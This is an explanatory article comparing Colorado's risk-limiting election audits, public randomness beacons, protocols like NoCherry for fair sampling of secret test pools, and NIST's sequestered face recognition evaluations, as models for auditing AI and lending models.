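Colorado's counties upload their files on day 10, and the state rolls the dice on day 13. Suppose B really won the race above, by 50,100 votes to 49,900, and somebody in the county office changed 1,100 records to give A a lead of 2,000. If the files are uploaded before the dice are rolled, 500 random draws have only about a 0.4% chance of missing all 1,100 altered records.

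If the state rolled the dice before the upload, the culprit could run the public software to see which 500 ballots would be sampled, leave those records alone and change 1,100 others. The board would find 500 perfect matches and confirm the wrong winner.

The manifest has to be final before the seed is known, too. Otherwise, an insider who knew the seed could reorder the batches so that the drawn numbers fell on boxes nobody had tampered with, or leave a box out. Fixing the selection method in advance also matters, because an official who could pick between two number generators after seeing the seed could choose between two samples.

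Georgia, which audits whole batches of ballots, lets the public check that its machine tallies have not changed. The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) reports that a state official posted a hash of the tallies on social media on 25 June 2026, the day the counties began counting. The state later released the tallies, so anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the posted hash.

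Colorado can't be as open with its cast vote records, because an unusual ballot may identify the person who cast it. Counties have to remove such votes from the file after the deadline for requesting a recount. The redacted file no longer matches the original hash, so an outsider with only that copy must rely on the state for that part of the check.

A randomness beacon, a public service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed intervals, could replace the dice, but election officials still seem to like dice. In November 2026, Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit by rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026), and Pennsylvania rolled dice to generate a 20-digit seed the same month.

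### The record since 2017

Colorado says its audits have never found a discrepancy caused by malfunctioning voting equipment. In November 2022 the audit found no discrepancies in statewide races, but several counties, including Kiowa, Lincoln and Routt, found some in local races and had to do a second round. CPR News, in *Colorado's ballot counting machines tallied votes securely and accurately, post-election audit finds* (2022), attributed such discrepancies mostly to human error during the audit. Up to then, no audit had led to a full recount.

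On 19 November 2026, Secretary of State Jena Griswold announced that the audit of the 3 November general election had also confirmed the count and had found no discrepancies arising from voting system errors, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). She certified the results on 27 November. KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026) gives the number of ballots as 2,738,648.

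Griswold had herself run for attorney general and won. An official in that position can do little to influence a seed set by public dice rolls or a board that the parties nominate. But the Secretary of State does have some discretion, because she chooses the target contests after seeing the early results. The board reads every contest on each card it pulls, but the risk limit covers only the targets. In 2024 the state removed much of that discretion by making every statewide race a target.

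The state is assessing its own system when it describes its record, although counties must report each discrepancy with an image of the ballot. Nine years without a wrong outcome is a good sign for the scanners, but it is little evidence of how well the audit would catch one. The evidence for the audit's ability to do so comes from its arithmetic and the order of its steps.

A sound audit doesn't oblige anyone to accept the result. After the June 2026 primary, Boulder County's board checked 289 ballots and found no discrepancies, yet the Republican member of the panel that certifies the county's results declined to sign. Boulder County's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026) reports that his reasons had more to do with statewide election policies and his disagreements with the Secretary of State. The majority certified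 the results.

### Ballots and future customers

Colorado's procedure applies well to a claim about a closed set of cases, such as how the bank's model decides the 50,000 applications already on file. But auditors usually want to know how the model will treat people who have not applied yet, and the procedure is a much weaker precedent for that.

The ballots form a nearly complete list. One county counts by hand and is exempt, and counties may leave out provisional ballots, which voters cast while officials check their eligibility. Officials know about these gaps and can state their size. Even small errors in the list matter. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a comparison audit keeps its risk limit only if there are at least as many machine records as ballots. Officials who are unsure of the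 number of ballots can add blank records, but this enlarges the sample. With the standard settings of the Kaplan-Markov method, the audit can finish only if the uncertainty is less than a fifth of the margin, or 0.4% of the ballots for a 2% margin.

Nobody can list next year's loan applicants or count them to within 0.4%. The auditor can only draw from past applicants and assume that future ones will be similar. If the bank starts advertising to students, or a recession changes who needs a loan, the result may be out of date even if the draw was honest.

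The right answer is also on the ballot itself, and two people from rival parties can usually agree on what the voter's marks mean (when they can't, the board records the disagreement). An auditor of a lending model has to wait to learn whether borrowers repay, and never learns whether rejected applicants would have. The auditor therefore has no equivalent of the full hand count that backs up every risk-limiting audit. If the model's sample looks bad, the auditor can fail the model or draw more items, but can't check the model against a complete set of answers.

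The clearest difference from an audit of a bank's model is that a Colorado county gains nothing from seeing the test data. The county learns on the night of the dice meeting which ballots the board will check, but by then its records are fixed and the ballots are in sealed boxes. Knowing the ballots earlier doesn't help either, because a county whose records match every ballot has counted them correctly. A bank can tune its model to past applications, so a model that fits all of them may reflect only that tuning.

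The ballots drawn in 2025 also couldn't help anyone cheat in 2026, because voters filled in new ones. Test items for a model can still help someone cheat after an audit, because the model's owner can train the next version on them. Suppose the auditor, rather than the bank, held the pool of 50,000 items, and for each audit drew 1,000 at random and showed them to the bank. The bank would have seen 2% of the pool after one audit and about a third after 20.

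## Drawing test items with public random numbers

Colorado can roll dice for its audits because it holds only a few statewide elections a year and can call a public meeting for each. Auditors who test models every week, for companies in several countries, need public random numbers at any time. A randomness beacon can supply them, and it keeps its past values online so that anyone can recheck an old draw.

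Colorado also publishes its list of ballots, but the holder of a pool of test items often has to keep the pool secret. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol called NoCherry, which lets outsiders check a random draw from a pool they cannot read. Its main example is a benchmark, a collection of test questions for comparing AI models. If the maintainer publishes the questions, developers may train on them. If it keeps them secret, nobody else can tell how many are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. The maintainer could publish a sample, but outsiders would suspect it of picking its best questions.

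Either side of a model audit could use NoCherry. An auditor with a secret pool of test items could use it to show the model owner a fair sample, then score the model on the rest. A bank that holds the pool, like the one with 50,000 loan applications, could use it to choose which applications the auditor tests the model on.

### Three questions from a pool of eight

Suppose an auditor holds eight secret questions, and the answer key is wrong for questions 2 and 4. The model's owner wants to see three of the eight before it accepts the test. A NoCherry-style draw works as follows.

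1. The auditor commits to the pool. It hashes each question, with its answer and a secret random string, and signs the list of eight hashes along with the number of questions to open. A hash of the signed list then stands for the whole pool.
2. The auditor sends the list to several independent servers, which record when it arrived.
3. The list names a beacon value that does not exist yet, such as the one due a few seconds later.
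4. When the beacon publishes that value, anyone who has the list can hash the value together with the pool's hash. The result is the seed.
5. Hashing the seed with a counter gives a series of large numbers. Real ones have up to 20 digits, but suppose they are 5,213, 7,402 and 1,888. Dividing 5,213 by 8 leaves a remainder of 5, and adding one gives question 6. Seven questions remain, and 7,402 divided by 7 leaves 3, which picks the fourth of them, question 4. With six left, 1,888 leaves 4, which picks the fifth, question 7.
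6. The auditor publishes questions 4, 6 and 7 with their random strings. Anyone can hash them and compare the results with the signed list. The other five stay secret.

In this draw the auditor has to show question 4, and the owner can see that the answer is wrong. If the auditor refuses, the owner should treat that as a failure. NoCherry picks the questions by shuffling the list instead of removing items one at a time, but both methods make every set of three equally likely.

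There are 56 such sets, and 20 of them contain neither faulty question, so an honest draw misses both faults 36% of the time. In general, when *k* of *n* items are faulty and the draw opens *m*, the chance of opening at least one faulty item is

1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If a benchmark of 1,000 questions has 50 faulty ones and the draw opens 100, the chance is over 99%. With ten faulty questions it is 65%, and with one it is 10%. The size of the pool hardly matters if the share opened stays the same. Ten faulty questions and a 10% sample give 67% for a pool of 100 and 65% for a pool of 10,000.

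NoCherry's batch mode draws a fixed number of items. In its per-item mode, each item gets its own pseudorandom number, and the holder has to open the item if that number falls below a cut-off. This suits a holder who adds items one at a time, but the sample size varies. With eight questions and a rate of three in eight, the holder would open none of them about 2% of the time. The difference between the modes matters most for small samples. If half of a pool of 100 is faulty and the rate is 1%, batch mode finds a faulty item half the time and per-item mode about 40% of the time.

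### The beacon and the clocks

The draw is fair only if the auditor can't predict the beacon's value when it commits. An auditor who knew the value could change a random string, recompute the draw in private, and repeat until the draw left out questions 2 and 4. This would take about three tries on average.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public randomness beacon, described in its *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*. The beacon began partly because the cryptographer Ron Rivest suggested that public randomness could help in auditing voting machines. About once a minute, it publishes 512 random bits, enough for a number of up to 155 digits. It mixes the output of at least two random number generators, then numbers, time-stamps and signs the result. The values also form a hash chain, so NIST could not alter an old one without breaking the links that follow.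 The format is still a draft. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues released it for comment in May 2019 in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, and NIST was still working on it in January 2025.

The signature and the chain show which value NIST published, but not whether anyone at NIST knew it earlier. A dishonest employee could pass the next value to an auditor, who could then arrange the pool so that the value selects the items the auditor wants. Operators can mix outside information, such as a news event, into a value to show that they did not compute it long in advance, but they would still see it shortly before everyone else.

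NoCherry therefore uses drand, a beacon that publishes a value every three seconds and is run by a group of organizations called the League of Entropy. A minimum number of members must cooperate to produce each value. A smaller group can't work out a value early, and no group can produce a second valid value for the same moment.

The servers sign a receipt with the commitment's arrival time, which is the evidence that the auditor committed before the beacon's value came out. The beacon can't show this itself. A server colluding with the auditor could backdate a receipt, so the owner decides beforehand which servers it will require receipts from. The draw is safe as long as at least one of those servers records the time honestly and too few of the beacon's members collude to compromise the beacon.

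If each server used the next beacon value after the list arrived, one list could get two different draws, because a new value might come out after the list reached one server but before it reached another. Karamuk and colleagues tested this rule with three local servers and the live beacon. When the copies arrived over 1.5 seconds, the servers disagreed in 30 of 60 trials. In NoCherry, the signed list names the current beacon round, and every server must use the value two rounds later. A server rejects any list that arrives less than a second before that value is due. Over 630 trials under this rule, the servers accepted 807 submissions and never disagreed.

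The rule leaves the sender two to five seconds to reach every server. Senders that took the current round from a public relay, which often lagged, reached all three servers in only 39 of 70 trials. Senders that also used their own clocks reached all three in 126 of 140 trials, and failed only when the experimenters had spread the arrivals over at least 2.5 seconds.

The method requires little computation or storage. On a laptop, committing to 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds, and checking a receipt took less than a quarter of a second. The list of hashes for a pool of that size takes about 6.7 megabytes. But the experiments did not measure delays between distant servers or errors in their clocks, and no one has used the current version in production. The security arguments are only sketched, without full proofs.

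### Redrawing until the result is good

The auditor with the eight questions learns that the draw includes question 4, and the owner has not yet seen any receipt. The auditor could hide this draw, change one random string and register the list again. Or it could register many versions of the pool beforehand, each with the same questions in a different order and under a different signing key, and show the owner only the version whose draw it prefers.

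Each version gets an independent draw, so five tries raise the auditor's chance of hiding both faulty questions from 36% to 89%. In a larger pool of 1,000 items, with ten faulty and 100 drawn, five tries raise the chance of hiding all the faults from 35% to 88%. If 50 of the 1,000 items are faulty, five tries give only about a 2% chance, but about 150 would give an even chance, and a laptop could prepare that many versions in seconds.

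NoCherry limits the auditor to one draw per name. The two sides agree in advance on which servers must sign and on a name, which consists of the auditor's signing key, a label for the series of audits and a sequence number. An honest server accepts only one list under each name. The owner requires a receipt from every server for the same list, so one honest server is enough to block a second version.

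An auditor who gets a bad draw could still abandon it, blame a server that did not respond and ask for a new name. The owner should therefore ask the servers directly which lists they hold. If any server has a list that the auditor signed under the old name, the audit must go ahead with that list or count as failed. The owner accepts a new name only if every server answers and none has a list under the old one. This rule is hard on an honest auditor whose list reached only two of the three servers. Naming a later beacon value would give the list more time to arrive.

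Anyone can create new signing keys, so the rule protects an owner only if the owner knows whose key it is and refuses to accept a substitute key. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry in a video benchmark that several institutions will run together, each joining by invitation under a single identity. The institutions will commit to their test cases and to the models' responses, and the benchmark's rules will require them to open whatever the beacon selects.

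Hidden tries also weaken deterrence. Suppose a holder has one faulty item, the draw opens 10% of the pool, and the holder cares only about its average gain. The holder has no incentive to cheat if the penalty for getting caught is at least nine times the gain from an undetected fault. If the holder can make five hidden tries, the penalty has to be at least 99,999 times that gain.

### The advantage of whoever reveals last

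Internet engineers were making public draws long before drand existed. Each year, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, randomly chooses the ten voting members of its nominations committee from a pool of volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes a method for the draw, which had around 100 volunteers a year at the time.

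The organizer publishes a numbered list of volunteers, an exact formula, and the names of a few future events, such as government lotteries, whose results will supply the random numbers. Afterward, anyone can join the results into a string, hash it with a counter, and pick names with the same division rule as in the example of eight questions. Eastlake's worked example uses two invented lotteries and a day of horse races, which produce the string 9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./, and the first hash picks volunteer 17 of 25.

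The formula leaves nothing to judgment. For instance, it sorts each set of numbers because some reports list lottery results in the order drawn and others from smallest to largest. Similarly, Brandão (2021) explains in *Randomness Beacon Applications* that an audit that uses public random numbers from a beacon also needs a precise description of how it uses them.

Eastlake also insists that the list never change after publication. Adding or removing one name would change the divisor, which could change every pick. The organizer instead leaves volunteers whose eligibility is in doubt on the list and skips any who turn out to be ineligible. An auditor could treat disputed test items the same way.

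Choosing a committee of ten from 100 people takes about 44 random bits if every possible committee is to have a chance, and a few lottery drawings can supply them. Choosing 1,000 loan applications from 50,000 in the same way would take about 7,000 bits, far more than one value from the NIST beacon contains. If the sample is generated from one such value, most of the possible samples can never come up. This does no harm in practice, because nobody knows how to tell numbers hashed from an unpredictable seed apart from truly random ones.

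The order of the sources matters because everyone knows the earlier results before the last one is decided. If a small horse race came after two national lotteries, someone who could influence the race could work out which finish would put their friends on the committee. Eastlake therefore puts the strongest source last and prefers a government lottery for it, because anyone able to rig a lottery would almost certainly do so for the prize.

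An owner and an auditor can make a seed together by each choosing a random string and combining the two with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The seed is random if at least one string is random and the other was chosen without knowledge of it, so each side needs to trust only its own string. But if the owner sends its string first, the auditor can choose a reply that produces any seed it wants.

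A commitment prevents this. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for adding random noise during privacy-protecting training, in which the owner commits to its string before the other side sends one. The owner never opens its string, because the noise has to stay secret. But in a draw of test items, the party that committed would have to open its string at the end so that both sides know the seed.

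That party still learns the seed first and can refuse to continue. In the example of eight questions, an auditor who could abandon one draw without penalty would raise its chance of hiding both faults from 36% to 59%. The simplest remedy is to treat a refusal as a failed audit, but the parties then have to decide how to handle genuine breakdowns.

Bell and colleagues recommend combining the NIST beacon's bits with those of other sources by XOR, so that the result is random if any one of them is. But the operator of a beacon that published last could still choose its value to get the result it wanted. In NIST's draft format, each pulse includes a commitment to the random value that will go into the next one. Whoever runs a draw can wait until every beacon has committed, then combine the values the beacons reveal. An operator can then no longer change its value, though it could still withhold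 the value by claiming an outage.

Another approach is to make the final calculation slow. *Public Randomness and Randomness Beacons*, from the research arm of the venture capital firm a16z crypto, describes UNICORN, which Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski proposed in 2015. All participants publish their strings, and someone feeds the combination into a verifiable delay function, which takes a long time to compute even on fast computers but is easy to check. The deadline for contributions passes before anyone can learn what result a particular string would produce.

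Even a well-made joint seed convinces only the parties that contributed to it, because an owner and an auditor who colluded could pick both strings beforehand and the exchange would look normal to the public. A beacon value is more useful when customers or regulators need to rely on the result, because neither party produced it.

### One audit set for several auditors

If five auditors check the same model, they will normally use five audit sets, and the owner has to run the model on all of them. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how a lottery result or the output of a public randomness beacon can give them all the same set. A public program generates each test item, such as a fictional loan application, from a string of random bits, and the same string always produces the same item.

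The parties first fix the program, the model, the scoring rules, and how they will turn the result of a public lottery into test items. After the draw, everyone can generate the same items. The owner runs its model on all of them once and saves the answers. Each auditor then checks the owner's claims by testing a small share of the items.

The audit set needs

*m* = 8 · ln(2*k*/δ) / *g*²

items, rounded up. Here *k* is the number of scoring rules, and δ is the chance that the set gives a misleading result for any of them. The gap *g* is the difference between the error in a claim that the auditor will tolerate and the error that it must catch. Suppose the owner claims a certain error rate for its model, and the auditor wants to accept the claim if it is within one percentage point of the truth and reject it if it is more than five points off. The gap is then four points. With one scoring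 rule and a 0.1% chance of a misleading set, the formula gives about 38,000 items. Ten scoring rules need only about 49,500.

Commit-sample-prove needed 10,000 items for a four-point gap, but it required a zero-knowledge proof covering all of them. The audit set here is larger partly because the auditors only spot-check the owner's results, so some of the gap has to allow for errors they miss. In the simplest version, the owner sends its result for each item and the auditor rechecks a random selection. If the owner's total for the set is off by more than one point, at least 1% of the individual results must be wrong. By the same arithmetic as for Colorado's ballots, an auditor who rechecks 688 items has a 99.9% chance of finding a wrong result. Couteau and colleagues also give a more elaborate version in which the owner sends much less data.

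The public value can't also decide which 688 items an auditor rechecks, because the owner would then know which 37,300 or so items nobody would check, and could misreport those. Each auditor must therefore draw fresh random numbers and keep them private until the owner has sent the results. The chance of error also applies to each auditor separately, so for a single guarantee covering 20 auditors, each has to run a check with a twentieth of the acceptable chance of error.

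The method assumes that the owner doesn't change the model after learning the public value, and that the auditors can get the model's answers to the items they recheck. Couteau and colleagues leave the first problem to other work. It would help if the owner committed to the model before the lottery and proved that the committed model gave the answers. When the owner releases a new version, a later lottery can easily supply new items, so training on the old ones helps little unless the owner has tuned the model to the program itself.

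### A fair draw from a biased pool

A result on generated loan applications may not hold for the bank's real customers, who may differ from the generated applicants. Couteau and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between any event's probability under the program that generates the applications and its probability in the real population. If that distance is one percentage point, the model's overall approval rate among real customers is within a point of its rate on generated ones. For a group that makes up 5% of the generated applicants, the same distance guarantees only that the two rates are within 50 points of each other, which is useless for a fairness test. The protocol doesn't measure the distance, and doing so may take a lot of real data.

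Real records avoid the problem, but each auditor then has to collect its own large sample. Several auditors could share a sample only if they all trusted whoever gathered and published it.

NoCherry has a similar limit. It shows that the opened items are a random sample of the committed ones, but Karamuk and colleagues say that the parties need other evidence that the holder left nothing out. The auditor with eight questions may have written 20, tried them on a similar model, and committed only the eight that model did worst on. The draws would still be fair, but the owner couldn't detect the missing 12 from the three opened questions, or even from all eight. The two sides therefore have to agree on what belongs in the pool before the auditor commits to it.

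## Face recognition tests on images held by NIST

NoCherry is meant for a pool of test data whose holder nobody fully trusts. Face recognition companies, by contrast, have long sent their software to NIST, the agency that runs the randomness beacon. NIST runs the software on millions of photographs that the developers never see and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. It needs no random draw because it can use whole collections of photographs, and no zero-knowledge proof because it does the testing itself. But developers and the public have to trust NIST with both the model and the test data.

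For years the programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page last updated in April 2025, it now has two parts. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that establishes who somebody is, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers software that analyses images in other ways, such as by judging their quality. The submission procedures did not change. Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, a trade press article from October 2026, reports more than 1,200 algorithms from more than 400 developers in one track.

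That track tests 1:1 verification, in which the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. In 1:N identification, the software searches for a face in a gallery of many people. In both tasks, the software converts each photograph into a template, a set of numbers describing the face, and compares templates to get a similarity score. A score at or above a chosen threshold counts as a match.

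The software misses a match when two photographs of the same person score below the threshold, and makes a false match when photographs of two different people score above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false matches, so NIST often reports the miss rate at a fixed false match rate, such as one in a million.

### From the agreement to the published report

A developer goes through these steps:

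1. It signs a paper agreement. In NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), which covers the 1:N track, NIST rules out anonymous participation and says that it will publish all results with the organization's name. A developer can withdraw without any mention in the final report only until NIST receives its software.
2. It writes its software to fit a fixed programming interface. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2023), in *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)*, specify functions that load the settings, turn images into a template and compare two templates. They leave the contents of the template to the developer, so NIST can run the software without knowing how it works.
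3. It runs the software on a validation package and sends NIST the results. NIST repeats the run to check that its own computers give identical outputs. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, warn that the validation images may not resemble the real test images and are no use for training.
4. It signs the compiled software with a private key and encrypts it with a key that NIST publishes. The signature shows who sent the file, and the encryption keeps everyone except NIST from reading it. NIST checks the signature against a code for the developer's key on the paper agreement.
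5. NIST runs the software on its own computers, first for validation and timing and then for the full test. The software must not contact a server or use anything except main memory unless the interface allows it. If NIST catches it trying, it will stop all of that organization's tests and delete the reports.
6. NIST publishes the error rates, including rates for particular groups of people and types of image, along with the software's speed and size. It reissues the report whenever a new algorithm completes the test.

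NIST also forbids the software to adapt to any data it receives during the test. Grother and colleagues explain that customers almost always use face recognition software as shipped, without training it further on their own images, and that NIST wants its tests to reflect this. The developer cannot swap the model once NIST has the file, so the test does not need a published commitment.

Commit-sample-prove leaves open how to count an owner's attempts, but the file name of each submission to NIST includes a count. Each developer numbers its first 1:1 submission 000 and adds one for each later submission, and NIST shows that number beside the result. A company can advertise its best score, but customers can see how many versions came before it.

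### Photographs that developers never see

NIST calls its images sequestered, which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) define in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* to mean that developers have no access to them for training or testing. They consider this important because developers very often supply software without seeing the customer's images. The programme history in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* includes a test on sequestered data as early as 2006.

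The 2021 report used six collections: frontal mugshots, profile mugshots, webcam photos, photos from immigration applications, photos from airport immigration lanes, and photos from kiosks for registered travellers. The largest gallery held one mugshot of each of 12 million people. To measure the effect of ageing, Grother and colleagues searched a gallery of the earliest photographs of 3.1 million adults, using 10.3 million photographs of them taken up to 18 years later.

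NIST describes the images to developers who cannot inspect them. In the 2019 answers, it gives an age range from a few months to at least 90 years, and a distance between the eyes of 40 to 300 pixels in mugshots and standard portraits. For passport and visa photos, it refers developers to the international standard that such photos roughly follow. For mugshots and press photographs, it names public collections that contain samples. The programme also uses images of child sexual abuse, which NIST cannot share, so it describes how the faces in them tend to look, including unusual head angles and hands or hair covering part of the face.

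No one can find mistakes in the images or their labels by reading a description of them. In March 2020 NIST adjusted its mugshot results after removing images that did not belong in the test, mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts, and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. Every algorithm's miss rate fell. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) also gives much lower error rates than earlier reports for a new set of mugshots with more accurate identity labels.

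Some labelling errors remain in the galleries. A few people appear under two identities, so when an algorithm correctly matches their photographs, the match is counted as a false positive. Developers could not have pointed out such cases, so NIST had to find the errors itself. NoCherry would let outsiders check a random sample, but only if NIST published people's mugshots.

### Differences between demographic groups

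In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of how face recognition accuracy varies with age, sex, and race or country of birth. NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government sources: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

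Government records gave the sex and age of the people in the photographs, but only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth, limited to 24 countries where relatively little long-distance immigration makes it a reasonable stand-in for race. They applied the same threshold to all groups because most real systems do.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred. Miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. On the immigration application photos, false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. False matches were more common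 among women than men, and more common among children and old people than middle-aged adults.

Some developers supplied highly accurate 1:N algorithms in which the researchers could detect no difference in false positives between groups.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, a trade group's account of the study, emphasises that error rates in verification are "absolutely low". Low rates can still differ a hundredfold between groups. Suppose a threshold gives one false match in a million comparisons for one group and one in 10,000 for another. At a passport gate, an impostor from the second group would still fail 9,999 times out of 10,000. But if the police used the same threshold to search a gallery of a million people from that group, they would get about 100 wrong matches per search, compared with about one in a gallery of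 the same size from the first group. Operators of large searches therefore set much stricter thresholds.

Because NIST held the photographs, neither developers nor critics of face recognition could pick the ones that supported their case. However, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that developers submit algorithms voluntarily. The study therefore doesn't cover companies that chose not to take part.

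### Masks drawn onto old photographs

When the pandemic made masks common in 2020, NIST could test software on images that had not existed when developers submitted it. NIST used a program to draw masks onto photographs so that it could use its large existing collections. The report of 30 November 2020, the second in a series on masks, covers 152 algorithms. Developers had submitted 65 of them since mid-March and the other 87 earlier.

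Nobody could have tuned those 87 algorithms to the masked images. The order of events was the same as in commit-sample-prove, with NIST's copy of the software in place of the commitment. Developers of the 65 newer algorithms knew about masks and could have trained on their own images of masked faces, which customers would have wanted them to do. The results for the older algorithms therefore show how software performs after a change its developers had not planned for, while those for the newer ones show what developers could do with a few months' warning.

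NIST measured how the masks affected both misses and false matches. It compared masked photographs with unmasked ones, and in the November report it also compared pairs of masked photographs. The drawn masks were simpler than real ones, which can slip below the nose or fog up a traveller's glasses. Only the masks were new. NIST had held the underlying photographs for some time, and developers who had taken part before may already have had scores on them.

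### Learning from the scores

A developer that never sees the photographs can still learn from its results. If it submits two versions of its software and builds on the one that scores better, it has adjusted to the test data. Grother and colleagues give this and the cost of computing as their reasons for accepting only one submission per track every four calendar months. Before the programme became continuous, tests took place two to four years apart, according to Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation*.

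A patient company can make many submissions even at a rate of one every four months. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, from November 2026, reports that the American company Paravision was on its 23rd, which would take more than seven years at that rate. The article cautions that repeated submissions do not by themselves bring an advantage, and some newcomers scored near the top on their first attempt.

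A developer that submits many versions of its software gains little from luck alone. Suppose a test contains a million pairs of photographs of the same person, and a developer submits 20 equally good versions that each miss 0.20% of the pairs on average. Even if the versions' mistakes were unrelated, the luckiest would probably score only about 0.008 percentage points better than the average. But the gaps between the top places are about that small. In November 2026, four developers shared the lead on mugshots with a miss rate of 0.20%, and 12 more followed at 0.21%. Tuning the software between submissions could produce a larger gain, because a developer can learn from its scores which kinds of image its software handles badly.

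Companies try to improve their rankings. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that an algorithm from the identity company Entrust rose from 289th place to 178th in one category in January 2026. An Entrust engineer said the next goals were the top 100 and then the top ten.

NIST sometimes deliberately gives developers feedback. In its 2024 test of face recognition in video, it sent participants report cards on 1 July and accepted new versions until 3 September (NIST, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, 2024).

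NIST's *MBE-Still Report*, on its 2010 test, describes visa images and mugshots of nearly four million people. Both kinds of photo were still central to NIST's tests in 2026, though it had replaced or corrected some of the files. NIST can reuse images because it never shows them to anyone, whereas commit-sample-prove needs new items for every audit.

NIST is now updating the data for its 1:N track. It stopped taking submissions on 30 October 2026 and planned to reopen on 30 November with several new collections that cover more cameras, more varied quality and longer gaps between photographs. Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules* reports that existing participants could submit immediately, without finishing their four-month wait.

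The first results on the new collections will come from software whose developers have had no scores on those images. If some companies tuned their software to the old collections, they should fall in the rankings relative to companies that did not. A drop in accuracy for all companies would be weak evidence of tuning, because the new images may also be harder.

From the reopening, newcomers to the 1:N track must first submit to the 1:1 track an algorithm that misses at most 2.5% of matches on one of the border collections, at a false match rate of one in a million. About seven in ten of the algorithms with a published result would qualify.

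### What each side has to take on trust

In the agreement, NIST promises to protect a submission as confidential business information, to give it to no third party without written permission, and to use it only for the test and for rerunning tests after errors. The promise applies "to the extent allowable by Federal law". The developer agrees not to bring any claim related to the test against the government or its contractors, so a company whose software leaked would apparently have no claim to compensation. Sending compiled machine code rather than source code gives the company some practical protection, but a skilled engineer can learn a good deal from machine code.

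The public has to trust that NIST ran every algorithm on the same images, labelled them correctly and didn't show them to a favoured company. NIST doesn't sell face recognition software, which removes the most obvious motive for cheating. In its 2021 report, NIST thanks three parts of the Department of Homeland Security, which uses face recognition at the border, for their support. A buyer of software has good reason to want an accurate test, but the department may care more about some uses, such as border control, than others.

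Outsiders cannot investigate a strange result because only NIST can rerun the test. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, on the report of 1 September 2026, gives a newcomer called Sparktex a miss rate of 0.53% on photographs from border kiosks, while the other leaders were between 3.7% and 4%. Two months later the same outlet named the Chinese company SenseTime as leader at 3.72% and did not mention Sparktex. This may be because of how the outlet compiled its rankings, or Sparktex's result may have been withdrawn or wrong.

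### When a buyer's photographs are different

NIST designed the programme to help US government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to use face recognition, and its photographs suit that purpose but may be much less useful to a bank or a shop. In November 2026 the best algorithms failed to match about 0.15% of genuine travellers when comparing visa photos with photos taken at the border, but close to 4% when the photos came from self-service kiosks, where people may not look straight at the camera. Biometric Update advises buyers to ask for results on the NIST collection closest to their own conditions.

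The error rate also depends on how the buyer will use the software. In the 2021 report, the most accurate algorithms failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches of a gallery of 12 million good portraits. That figure applies when an investigator reviews the candidates. An unattended system needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms. When Grother and colleagues allowed a false alarm in only one search in a thousand, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people they should have found. The other leading algorithms missed more than 8%.

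Developers don't always draw attention to such limits. In Biometric Update's *Youverse highlights population-scale facial recognition accuracy in NIST evaluation*, from August 2026, an executive of the identity company Youverse calls its result "a powerful validation". The company identified 99.57% of people in a gallery of 1.6 million, and says searching at this scale could support access control and anti-money-laundering checks. But the score came from frontal mugshots, and a bank's customers often photograph themselves at home in poor light.

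The product may also differ from the tested software. The agreement does not require a submission to be on sale or in use, and many are prototypes. Biometric Update recommends that buyers write the exact tested version into the contract. If NIST published a hash of each submitted file, a buyer who received the same file could check that the hash matched, much as customers could check a model's weights in the zero-knowledge schemes. But if the vendor rebuilt the software for the buyer's computers, the hash would change and the buyer would again have to trust the vendor.

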